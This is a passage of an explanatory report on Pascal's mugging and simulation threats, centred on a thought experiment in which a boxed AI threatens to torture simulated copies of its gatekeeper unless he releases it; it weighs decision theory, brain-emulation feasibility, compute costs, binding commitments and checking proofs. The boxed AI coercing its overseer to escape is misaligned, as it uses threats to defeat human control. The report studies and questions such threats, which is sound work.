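This is convincing advice for dealing with street swindlers, but it doesn't solve the mathematical problem. Without a leverage penalty, the costs of attracting liars are too small to matter. A million liars would cost her five million dollars, which is negligible compared with even a 1 in 10³¹⁶ chance of saving a googolplex lives. She could add that simulated people who think as she does face muggers of their own, so the costs of a gullible policy also grow with the size of the simulated world. That might narrow the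 gap between the costs and the lives at stake, but it gives no reason to expect the costs to be greater.

### What it costs to ignore the mugger in other ways

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any rule for dealing with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes has at least one serious drawback. Their result can easily be adapted to a series of threats that starts with one certain death. Each later threat would kill ten times as many people as the one before and is 99% as likely to be carried out, so it seems worse. After 2,000 steps, the threat is about two chances in a billion of killing 10²⁰⁰⁰ people. Someone who thinks this is worse than one certain death is *reckless*, and a mugger can exploit her. Someone who thinks that at some step the slightly lower probability makes up for ten times as many deaths is *timid*. The only other option is to say that each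 threat is worse than the one before but the last isn't worse than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

**Bounded utility** limits how bad any outcome can be. Peter de Blanc showed in 2007 that, in a setting much like the mugger's, expected utilities have definite values only if utility is bounded. The drawback is timidity. Suppose Mara's concern levels off smoothly towards a maximum equal to ten billion deaths, so that *n* deaths count as *B*(1 − *e*^(−*n*/*B*)), with *B* at ten billion. She would then prefer a 99.9% chance of a trillion deaths and a 0.1% chance of none to a hundred billion deaths for certain, because a hundred billion is already so close to the maximum. Her bound also protects her only from very unlikely threats. A threat with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being carried out can count for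 at most a hundredth of a death, but one with a one-in-ten-thousand chance can count for as much as a million deaths. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* suggests a less arbitrary bound. A human brain has a finite number of possible states, so most of 3↑↑↑3 simulated humans would be duplicates, and duplicates may not matter much. The mugger can answer that he will simulate larger minds.

**Ignoring tiny probabilities** means treating any chance below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton calls this *Nicolausian discounting*, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. The threshold can't be very high. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks and take steps to prevent them. Suppose Mara sets it at one in a billion. She can dismiss the man in the alley, but not a sender whose threat has one chance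 in ten thousand of being real. As long as the threat stays above the threshold, that sender can keep adding victims to make it stronger. Mara must also decide what to count as a single risk. If a factory leak gives each of a billion people one chance in ten billion of dying, every individual risk is below her threshold, so judging them one at a time would lead her to ignore a leak that has almost a 10% chance of killing somebody.

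**The chance that paying causes equal harm** could cancel the threat, since the mugger might kill the people because Mara pays, or spare them because she refuses. Readers raised this under Yudkowsky's original post, and he replied that the two probabilities would have to be *exactly* equal. They almost certainly aren't, since people who make threats are at least slightly more likely to carry them out against those who refuse. If refusing gives the victims a 0.01% chance of dying and paying gives them a 0.009% chance, the difference is one in a hundred thousand. The threat is then ten times weaker, and the mugger can make up for it by claiming ten times as many victims. The difference could also favour refusing, if Mara has reason to think that this mugger punishes people who pay. A larger *N* would then strengthen her reason to refuse as much as it would otherwise have strengthened her reason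 to pay.

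## Could anyone simulate a person well enough to make the threat real?

So far, this report has treated *t*, the probability that the threat is real, as an estimate Mara or Dave already has when reading the message. But *t* depends partly on whether anyone can make copies of a person, which depends on what the threatener wants from the copies.

Whoever threatens Dave may want a simulation that predicts his answer, one that can suffer, or one that can't tell it isn't the original. A simulation can do any one of these without the others. A table of which gatekeepers gave in last year might predict Dave's answer well without anyone suffering. A simulated stranger could suffer without revealing anything about Dave. A simulated man who believes he has worked in Dave's lab for years may be unable to tell that someone invented him, yet still decide differently from Dave.

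| What the threatener relies on | Must predict the target | Must be able to suffer | Must be unable to tell that it isn't the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's concern for simulated people | No | Yes | No |
| A selfish target's doubt about being the original | No | Yes | Yes |
| A forecast of the target's answer | Yes | No | No |

If Mara cares only about women who share her memories, the simulated people must have those memories. If Dave treats his answer as determining what his copies do, the copies must decide as he does, so prediction matters in his case too.

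### Predicting a particular person

Language models can already imitate particular people with some success. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, took part in five experiments and played five economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the paper) what each person had said in the interview, told it to imitate that person, and asked it questions from the General Social Survey without showing it the person's answers. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks after first answering them.

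| Source of the predicted answer | Share matching the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given both, and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

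*Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study that simulates how adults judge Canada's AI strategy, cites an earlier result from this work that the imitations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own. This figure makes the imitations seem closer to duplicates than they are, because people's answers are so alike that always guessing the most common one scores 75% on the same scale. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency the model closes, which is about two thirds when it has the interview and surveys.

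The interviews seem to capture something about the individual. Peng and colleagues reported that imitations built from demographic facts do little to distinguish one person from another, and Park and colleagues found the same. Those imitations agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time. Imitations that used the interview and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64%.

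A threat is more like the economic games than a survey, because the person has something to lose. In the games, the extra information didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the richest imitations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, about the same as guessing the sample's average choice every time (0.28). People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The imitations also leaned too far towards whatever earned the most money, which is a serious fault in a model of a gatekeeper, who might refuse out of pride or anger. The games involved small sums and nobody threatened the players, so they are only rough evidence of how well a model would predict Dave.

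Still, this is far from the accuracy that some of the earlier arguments need. In *Mechanical Blackmail*, refusing was the better policy only if the blackmailer's predictions were right more than about 99.9% of the time. (People's inconsistency over two weeks isn't a ceiling, because a copy made five minutes ago would have had little time to drift.)

### Why a good prediction isn't a duplicate

Even a model that matched all of a person's survey answers might not be a copy of that person. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. If a participant mentions that he is a full-time student, the model can infer that he probably has no supervisor at work. A friend could make the same inference without having any of the student's experiences.

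*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A *simulation*, in the report's narrow sense, matches a system's outputs. An *emulation* matches them by reproducing the internal processes that cause them, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can write in the person's style and express their views. But if you ask it about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the person's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

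The diary model's cries of pain would therefore be poor evidence of what the author would feel, since the model could produce the right words by a quite different process. That doesn't prove the model feels nothing, but a threat to make a copy of Mara suffer as she would is much more credible if the copy is an emulation.

### How much of a brain has anyone emulated?

Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity and a working model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far researchers had got by September 2025.

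| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | The whole nervous system, in several individuals | Crawling and simple responses to surroundings |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming, among others |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
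| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Human-sized networks, with wiring estimated from brain scans |

In the most impressive case, Shiu and colleagues built a model from the wiring of more than 127,000 fly neurons and adjusted only one number, which sets how strongly every synapse acts. They stimulated simulated taste and touch neurons and compared the results with experiments on real flies, and 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. The model can predict which neurons help extend the fly's mouthparts when it tastes sugar, but nothing in it corresponds to getting hungry. It also has no body, its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how a brain works from hour to hour.

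Research on the worm C. elegans suggests that a map of a nervous system's wiring may not be enough to simulate it. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, and it has only about 300 neurons, yet models of it still reproduce only basic behaviour. One reason is that wiring alone doesn't determine how signals travel. When Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, the signals often differed from what they would expect from the wiring, because some signals travel outside the synapses.

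No one has yet mapped the wiring of a whole human brain. The one cubic millimetre that has been mapped contains about 16,000 cells, and the original release included only 104 that people had fully checked. Imaging a whole human brain at that level of detail within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Recording the activity of every neuron in a living human brain may never be possible. If it isn't, researchers would have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry, and they don't yet know which details matter.

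Lu and colleagues have run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, on about 14,000 graphics chips. It could predict people's emotional ratings of pictures moderately well (a correlation of about 0.66). But the team estimated its connections from scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes, so it doesn't copy any person's actual wiring, and there's no reason to think it has anyone's memories.

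To map synapses, researchers preserve the brain with chemicals, remove it and usually cut it into extremely thin slices. Mara would not survive this, so the senders could not copy her this way and still threaten her. Scanners that leave the brain intact can't pick out single neurons. Copying a living person from her brain would therefore require a technique that nobody has demonstrated.

A copy of Mara would also remember reading all this, and its makers might live centuries later, when this information is out of date. But if she were such a copy, the world would be very different from what she believes, and Elga allows a default bias against such hypotheses.

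### What would Armstrong's threat cost to run?

Even if an AI somehow had a good enough model of Dave, it would still need the computing power to run the copies. In a report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) considered four ways of estimating the brain's computing power and consulted more than thirty experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does.

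Carlsmith's figure is best treated as a low estimate for emulation, because a machine might match Dave's performance at every task using methods that need less computation than his brain's. A copy that suffers as he would could need far more. The 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

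Armstrong's AI threatens several million copies with a thousand years each. If there were three million copies, they would live through three billion years in total, or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations per simulated second for each copy, that would take roughly 10³² operations. Replaying five minutes for a million copies would take 3 × 10²³ operations, about 300 million times fewer.

For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues cite xAI's Colossus cluster, whose 100,000 H100 chips could in theory perform over 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. The table shows how long a cluster of that speed would need.

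| What the AI runs | At 10¹⁵ operations a second per copy | At 10¹⁸ | At 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies, five minutes each | 50 minutes | 35 days | 95 billion years |
| One copy, 1,000 years | 3.7 days | 10 years | 10 trillion years |
| Three million copies, 1,000 years each | 30,000 years | 30 million years | 3 × 10¹⁹ years |

These times assume that every operation is useful, that low precision is good enough, and that simulating the room, the terminal and Dave's body takes no computation. On the lowest estimate, the AI would need less than an hour to produce a million gatekeepers who are unsure whether they are simulated, but it couldn't carry out the torture on the scale it threatens. Even a cluster a hundred times as fast would need 300 years to simulate that much torture.

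The times also assume that the cluster can run a mind at any speed. It would have to run a copy at 100,000 times normal speed to put it through a thousand years in under four days. Lu and colleagues' network ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain. At that speed, a copy would need more than five hours to relive Dave's five minutes, and over 65,000 years to live through a thousand.

Memory may be an even tighter limit than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons need the same, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. The Blackwell Ultra, a recent chip, holds 288 gigabytes, so holding one person would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of them. This means that 100,000 chips fast enough to run 100,000 copies at normal speed would have only enough memory for a dozen or two.

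The AI can't avoid this work by simulating the five minutes once and then duplicating the result, because copies that appear only when the torture starts don't add to Dave's doubt while he is deciding.

The AI could instead threaten less torture. At the lowest computing rate, a week on the cluster would be enough to torture a million copies for about 17 hours each, or fewer copies for longer. If the harm to a copy is proportional to how long the torture lasts, the amount of computing determines the product *N* × *H*. Only that product matters to someone moved by concern, or to a selfish causal reasoner who uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), so dividing the computing differently doesn't change the threat's strength against them. Against a selfish causal reasoner who uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with the narrow class and thinks the threat is probably a bluff, the threat is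 strongest with a single copy. As *N* increases, his credence in being a copy barely rises, while each copy's share of the torture shrinks. Going from one copy to a million makes the threat about half a million times weaker against him.

### Can anyone copy a man through a text terminal?

Several readers of Armstrong's story objected that the AI cannot learn enough about Dave to simulate him. It has talked to him for 23 seconds in all, through a text terminal. One reader compared this to squeezing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes.

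This is a strong argument against the possibility of a *faithful* copy. Even the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues collected averaged only 6,491 words, or about 300,000 bits at six characters a word. The lowest storage estimate in the 2008 roadmap for a human brain is 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 16 billion times as much. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of what is in Dave's brain is in everyone's and the AI may already know it, but the AI would still have to learn from Dave what sets him apart from other people.

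The objection is weaker against prediction. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Predictions can therefore be nearly as accurate with much less text, though the remaining 20% of each interview was still far longer than anything Dave could say in 23 seconds. An AI with access to his emails or staff records would also have more information about him than the terminal shows.

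The usual reply is that the copy doesn't have to be faithful, because a simulated person has no original to compare himself with. Suppose the real Dave grew up in Hull as an only child, and the AI invents a gatekeeper who remembers growing up in Leeds with a brother. The invented man remembers no other childhood and is as sure of it as Dave is of his own, so he can't notice the mistake.

This shows that Dave can't rely on feeling that his memories are real, but not that he should be as unsure as Dr. Evil. Elga's indifference principle covers people whose experiences match, and these two men's don't. If the AI honestly announced that all its simulated gatekeepers remember Leeds, Dave would know that he wasn't one of them. The AI does better to keep the details secret, because then any gatekeeper might suspect that it invented him.

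Dave then has to ask how likely an invented gatekeeper would be to have memories like his. His detailed memories are evidence that he is real if the AI's invented lives are usually less detailed, but not if the AI can invent lives as varied and coherent as real ones. Suppose there is one chance in ten thousand that the AI has made a million gatekeepers, and only one invented life in a thousand would be as detailed as his. Under SIA, accounting for his memories lowers his credence in being invented from 99% to about 9%, which is still far above the threshold of about one in a thousand from the earlier examples.

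He also has to trust his judgement of how rich his memories are. People seldom notice in a dream that they can't remember how they got there, and an AI might make the men it invents just as incurious.

### What if a program can't feel anything?

One reader asked how the AI would build pain out of algorithms and bytes. Even a complete brain emulation might not settle this, because it could reproduce everything a brain does and people could still disagree about whether it felt anything. Let *f* be the probability that a simulated person of this kind can feel.

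For someone moved by concern, *f* reduces the expected harm from *tNH* to *tfNH*. In the earlier example with a million copies, if Mara added up her copies' welfare, she expected refusal to be 100,000 times as bad as losing the vault. If she is 99% sure that programs feel nothing, refusal is still 1,000 times as bad, so she presses.

When the threat relies on Mara doubting whether she is a copy, *f* affects *q*, her credence that she is one. She knows that she is having experiences, because she can see the screen, so if programs can't feel, she isn't a program. Her scepticism about whether programs can feel therefore lowers *q*. It doesn't change *H*, since any copy that feels at all may feel the whole torture. A program without feelings could print the same argument and reach the same conclusion about itself, but it would have no experiences, so nobody would be mistaken.

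Suppose she is selfish, reasons causally, trusts the senders completely and doubts only whether programs can feel. She will still give in unless she thinks the probability that programs can feel is below 1/1001.

| Simulated copies | She refuses under SSA if *f* is below about | She refuses under SIA if *f* is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | One in a billion |

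Ordinary scepticism isn't enough for her to refuse. Someone who thinks it 95% likely that programs feel nothing should still press the button if she shares Mara's other assumptions. (And no amount of scepticism about programs helps Dr. Evil if his duplicate is flesh and blood.)

The value of *f* may depend on how the senders make the copy. Someone who thinks that pain comes from what neurons do has more reason to attribute pain to a detailed emulation of Mara than to a language model playing her. The threatener could plausibly run the language model today, but running it would be weak evidence that anyone is in pain. He can't yet build the emulation.

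Even a copy that can feel might not suffer in the way the threat describes. The simpler models behind Zanichelli and colleagues' computing estimates leave out the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories. A person simulated on such a model for a thousand years would feel each moment but would not remember the centuries before it. This makes no difference to *H* if torture is only as bad as the sum of its painful moments. But if much of the harm comes from remembering past pain and dreading more, *H* is smaller than the thousand years suggest. To make it larger, the AI would need a more elaborate copy, which would probably take more computing power.

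## How could the target tell a real threat from a bluff?

Even if the boxed AI could make copies of Dave that suffer, he still has to judge whether it would hurt them. Once he has refused, torturing copies uses up computing time and doesn't get the AI out. Several readers of Armstrong's story concluded that the threat must be a bluff, because the AI would do better to spend the time planning its next attempt.

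### Would the AI carry out the harm?

The tree below shows the choices in order, with illustrative payoffs. Dave is impartial, so he counts the copies' pain as a loss.

- The AI makes no threat: AI 0, Dave 0.
- The AI threatens Dave.
  - Dave releases it: AI +100, Dave −10.
  - Dave refuses.
    - The AI tortures the copies: AI −1, Dave −100.
    - The AI leaves them alone: AI 0, Dave 0.

If Dave refuses, the AI gets 0 for leaving the copies alone and −1 for harming them, so it leaves them alone. Dave can foresee this, so he refuses. Game theorists call a threat like this *non-credible*. Creating the copies before Dave answers doesn't help the AI, because he can't see inside the machine. Saying that the copies exist puts as much pressure on him as running them.

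A binding commitment would remove the AI's final choice of whether to carry out the torture. If Dave knows the AI has altered itself so that a refusal sets off the torture automatically, he releases it, because he would lose 100 by refusing and only 10 by releasing it. But if he doesn't know about the commitment, he refuses, and the AI ends up worse off for carrying out torture that gained it nothing.

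The AI might also want later gatekeepers to take its threats seriously. With these payoffs, torturing Dave's copies is worthwhile if it raises the next gatekeeper's chance of giving in by more than one percentage point. However, *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that reputations require accurate monitoring and patient players. An AI that expects its makers to delete it has little reason to be patient, and nobody outside the box can watch what it does to a copy. Engineers could check afterwards by saving the AI's memory and searching it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies such commitments, where others can detect a breach after the fact. The paper uses them to make every player better off, but a threatener could use them too. The AI has a reason to keep its word if the engineers will tell the next gatekeeper whether it did.

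One reader suggested that the AI could promise to torture Dave's copies later, if it ever escapes by other means. It would then have far more computing power than it has in the box, so it would be more able to carry out the threat. But its motive for doing so would be as weak as before, because it would already be free.

An AI that chooses by policy, as an updateless Dave does, might torture the copies even when it no longer gains by doing so. Threatening every gatekeeper and always following through benefits the AI if more than about one in a hundred gives in. Threatening everyone and never following through benefits it slightly more, unless gatekeepers can tell the two kinds of AI apart. Any reason the AI has for keeping its word therefore depends on someone being able to check whether it will.

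### What could the AI show him?

Dave would need to know that the AI can predict him, that it is running copies who can feel, and that it will hurt them. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

| Evidence | Can it predict him? | Are there conscious copies? | Will it hurt them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes down his next words before he says them | Yes | Weak evidence | No evidence |
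| It repeats his memories | Weak evidence | Weak evidence, unless he never told anyone | No evidence |
| He inspects the machine | Possibly | Can rule them out, but can't show that a program feels | Only if the code he reads is the code that runs |
| It proves that it has bound itself | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, if the proof and the machine are sound |

Suppose Dave thinks there is a one in ten thousand chance that the AI is running conscious copies of him, and a one in a hundred chance that it can predict him without any. The AI then correctly writes down a long sentence that he is about to say. If either method would have produced the sentence and a lucky guess would not have, his credence that the AI is running copies rises to about 1%. Further correct predictions will raise it only if copies would predict him better than a model without them. If copies would always get such sentences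 right and a model without them would be right only half the time, ten more successes in a row would bring his credence to about 91%.

Even the first step, to 1%, could change what Dave does. If he is selfish, uses causal decision theory, and applies the self-sampling assumption with the narrow class, his threshold is about one in a thousand, so he refused at one in ten thousand. At 1% he gives in if he is sure that the AI would hurt the copies, but he still refuses if he thinks there is only a one in twenty chance that it would. Correct predictions, however many, don't show whether the AI would hurt the copies, since it might run them only to forecast his answer.

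An AI could learn Dave's memories more easily than he might expect. He may have mentioned his childhood dog in an email he has forgotten. It would be more worrying if the AI recited a memory he is sure he never shared, but this would be better evidence that he is simulated than that the AI has scanned him. Nobody can yet read a memory out of a living brain, whereas an AI that invented Dave would know all his memories because it wrote them.

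Inspecting the machine is most useful for exposing a bluff, because a computer with too little memory to simulate one person can't be simulating a million. Even if the machine is big enough, the programs on it may not feel anything, and the AI's code may not show what it will do. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, warn that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. If the target is himself simulated, the machine he inspects is part of the simulation and may not match the real one.

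### Can Dave trust a proof from a cleverer mind?

A mathematical proof that the AI's program will torture the copies after a refusal seems like the best evidence. One reader asked how Dave could be sure that the proof contained no deliberate flaw too subtle for him to find. He could use a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which people write proofs that a small trusted program, the *kernel*, verifies.

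The kernel can accept an invalid proof. According to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the kernel mishandled a certain kind of nested definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a false statement, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

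A sound kernel isn't enough to make a proof trustworthy either. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed with check marks because of a fault in a function for cutting up text, outside the kernel's logic. A test report quoted on jmason.ie (2026) describes a program that had been proved correct in Lean. The application code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the tester found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One came from a requirement that nobody had written down, and the other was in underlying software that the proofs assumed was correct.

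People found and reported these faults, but Dave's adversary would be looking for one to exploit. Suppose Dave thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI this capable could get a false proof past his checker, and that an uncommitted AI would do so if it could. A proof that passes then favours a real commitment by at most 20 to 1, however long it is. Passing several independently written checkers would be stronger evidence. Dave still couldn't learn from them whether the program in the proof is the one running in the box, or whether what is labelled torture in the proof hurts anyone.

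### Why would anyone check?

Dave would rather the AI couldn't make the commitment, so he has no apparent reason to study the proof of it. An AI in his place could follow the proof, but it would have no apparent reason to study it either.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a small game with the same structure. The first player can look ahead, without penalty, to see what the second will do. If the first player doesn't look, the second has one action that is best whatever the first does. The first can plan around that action, and gets 2 while the second gets 1. If the first player looks, the second can gain by choosing the other action, knowing that the first will see it and adapt. The first then gets 1 and the second gets 2. So the ability to look can hurt the player who has it, even when looking is voluntary and carries no penalty.

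Dave may still find it hard to avoid looking. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI has already bound itself. If he refuses without looking, his expected loss is 1 (1% of 100). If he looks first and releases the AI only if he finds a commitment, his expected loss is 0.1 (1% of 10). Looking can't change what the AI has already done, so if Dave follows causal decision theory, he looks. But if the AI can predict that he will look, it has a reason to bind itself, and he loses 10 for certain.

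Someone who takes the AI's commitment as already settled has a reason to check it, even though being disposed to check gives the AI a reason to make it. The same conflict arises over whether to keep to a policy of refusal after a threat has arrived. A human who can't follow the proof avoids this conflict, but an AI that understood the code as soon as it received it might be unable to avoid checking.

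Dave should check, however, if he already thinks the chance of a commitment is above 10%. He would otherwise release the AI, so checking can't hurt him and might expose a bluff. An AI that had really bound itself would want him to look, so if it frightens him and then won't let him inspect anything, he should suspect that it is bluffing.

### When does it pay to simulate an opponent?

Programs that can read each other's code have much less trouble with commitments when the aim is mutual cooperation. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of its own code, and FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for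 each other forever, because a result in logic called Löb's theorem lets both complete their proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses a similar program that cooperates with cooperative opponents and that no opponent can exploit.

Each of these programs gains by being read. In a threat, only the threatener does.

Kovařík and colleagues found that simulation helps most when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. In one example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it steals, she loses her savings and the company gets $150,000, so without more information she turns the offer down. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times in six and otherwise trusts it, and the company makes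 it steal only 7% of the time. On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and the company $25,000.

In other games, one player's ability to simulate the other hurts both. Someone might turn down a profitable partnership because the partner could simulate her to learn her password and empty her savings account.

The result closest to Dave's case concerns games such as *Chicken*, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each player has one stable outcome in their favour. If one player is paid to simulate the other, and so always does it, the outcome that favours the simulator disappears. The simulated player in effect moves first, and the simulator can only make the best reply to what it sees. An AI that simulates a stubborn Dave is in this position, because its best reply to a refusal is to leave the copies alone. But Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator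 never carries out a non-credible threat, so the result doesn't apply to an AI that has bound itself to carry out its threat.

They also assume that simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, but it may reveal only the odds. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that trust can then collapse again. In its example, the company can use an AI that is honest only about 83% of the time, just often enough that Alice would still trust it after looking. Paying to look then gains her nothing, so she stops, and the company has no reason to be honest. The paper proves that such simulation never helps when the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. Dave is in this position, because he answers before the AI decides what to do to the copies. If he could inspect the AI's odds, it would need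 to commit to torture only slightly more than 10% of the time, and if he expected that, he would gain nothing by paying to inspect it.

Doubt about being simulated can influence even an agent that doesn't care what happens to it in a simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), two AIs watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The simulated AIs watch one too, and so on, with a small chance at each level, say 1%, that no further simulation runs. Only the real AIs' choices affect the payoffs, so a threat of torture inside the simulation wouldn't influence these agents. But each of them is probably in a simulation that its opponent is watching, so it has a reason to cooperate. The game is equivalent to playing the original one repeatedly without knowing when it will end.

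Like repeated games, this game allows extortion as well as cooperation. One AI could demand that the other let itself be exploited whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten, and defect if the other ever refuses. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if they all think they will gain, because each has to hand the decision to a program that the device can simulate, and Dave has not agreed to do that.

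### Does the threat refute itself?

Some readers of Armstrong's story thought that Dave could dismiss the threat without any evidence. One argument relies on every copy of Dave also facing an AI that claims to run copies. If a real AI runs a million copies, a million and one Daves read the claim, and a million of them face an AI that runs no copies. If the simulated AIs can run simulations of their own, nearly all Daves still face such an AI, because about 999,999 in every million are on the lowest level, however many levels the computer can hold.

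If anyone is running copies, the claim to be doing so is false for nearly everyone who reads it, because those readers are themselves copies. The claim's probable falsehood therefore can't reassure Dave that he is outside a simulation. At most, he can stop worrying about further copies being run inside any simulation he is in.

The argument does cause trouble for Armstrong's trustworthy AI. If its design prevents it from ever telling a falsehood, it can't show the copies a message saying "I am running copies of you", so a Dave who reads those words must be the original. The AI can avoid this by choosing words that are true for both the original and the copies. In Elga's example, the Philosophy Defense Force writes that it has made a duplicate of Dr. Evil, which is true whether the reader is Dr. Evil on the moon or the duplicate in the lab.

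Another argument is that an AI that already controlled Dave wouldn't need to ask him for anything. Pressing a copy's button doesn't release the AI, and if the AI could hurt the man with the working button, it could torture him until he pressed it. This shows that no one is both within the AI's reach and able to let it out. But the threat only requires a man who can release the AI and can't tell that he is out of its reach. The AI asks the copies only because their situation has to match his.

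The AI could get the same effect by lying about the copies, so the argument is still a good reason for Dave to suspect a bluff, unless he knows that the AI has bound itself.

One reader proposed a test in which Dave dares the AI to cause him a minute of physical pain, which it can't do if he is really outside. He promises to release the AI if it succeeds and delete it if it fails. Dave learns almost nothing if he feels no pain, because an AI that wants its copies of him to stay in doubt wouldn't hurt them either. A copy who felt pain would know he was simulated, and the AI has no reason to accept his offer because a copy can't release it.

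## Can simulations be used to defend against such threats, or to deter an AI?

Someone who can't tell whether a simulation threat is real might answer it with simulations of his own. In Elga's example, Dr. Evil could have prepared before any letter came by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. On reading the letter, he should then think that he is probably one of those brains, and so he should refuse to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could have preempted this by making thousands of brains that it would torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil could have made millions. Elga calls this a *brain race*, a term he credits to Stephanie Lewis, and he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on one.

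### Who wins a brain race?

Suppose the Force has made one copy and Dr. Evil has installed 100 brains. Including Dr. Evil, 102 individuals are reading the letter, and by indifference he has about a 1% chance of being any particular one. If he surrenders, he has a 98% chance of facing torture, because he could be any of the brains in his own vats, whereas if he holds out, he faces torture only if he is the Force's copy.

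| Force's copies | Dr. Evil's brains | Chance of torture if he surrenders | Chance of torture if he holds out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | Surrender |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% | Hold out |
| 1 | 100 | 98% | 1% | Hold out |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 91% | Surrender |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | Hold out |

If each side has one brain, he faces the same risk of torture whether or not he surrenders. He holds out because surrendering could also lose him the battlestation. One brain is therefore enough to cancel the threat from one copy, and the other 99 are a reserve. If torture is much worse than surrender, the side with more brains wins, though a side with fewer can still win by making its torture worse.

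Dr. Evil is in effect making a simulation threat against himself. The brains in his vats needn't suffer, because they reason as he does and hold out too. The Force's copy also holds out, however, and does suffer. Unlike a mere resolution to refuse, the vats still give a selfish causal reasoner a reason to hold out after the letter arrives, because he may be one of the brains in them.

An anonymous referee told Elga that this defence undermines itself. Dr. Evil believes in the brains only because he remembers making them. If he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he made them and is not one of them. Elga replies that the memory is good evidence of what Dr. Evil did, but not of whether the person remembering it is Dr. Evil. As before, this assumes that nobody can invent memories from nothing. If somebody could, the man reading the letter would have less reason to think the brains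 exist.

### Rewards for refusing

One reader of Armstrong's story proposed a defence that Dave could set up after hearing the threat. Dave commits to asking a superintelligent AI, once he has succeeded in building one, to spend a significant fraction of a galaxy's resources on copies of him, each in the situation he was in five minutes before he made the commitment. Every copy that refuses to release the boxed AI gets a surprise party, followed by a blissful life. The boxed AI has only a metre-wide cube of present-day hardware, so it can't make nearly as many copies. Dave should therefore think he is much more likely to be rewarded for refusing than punished.

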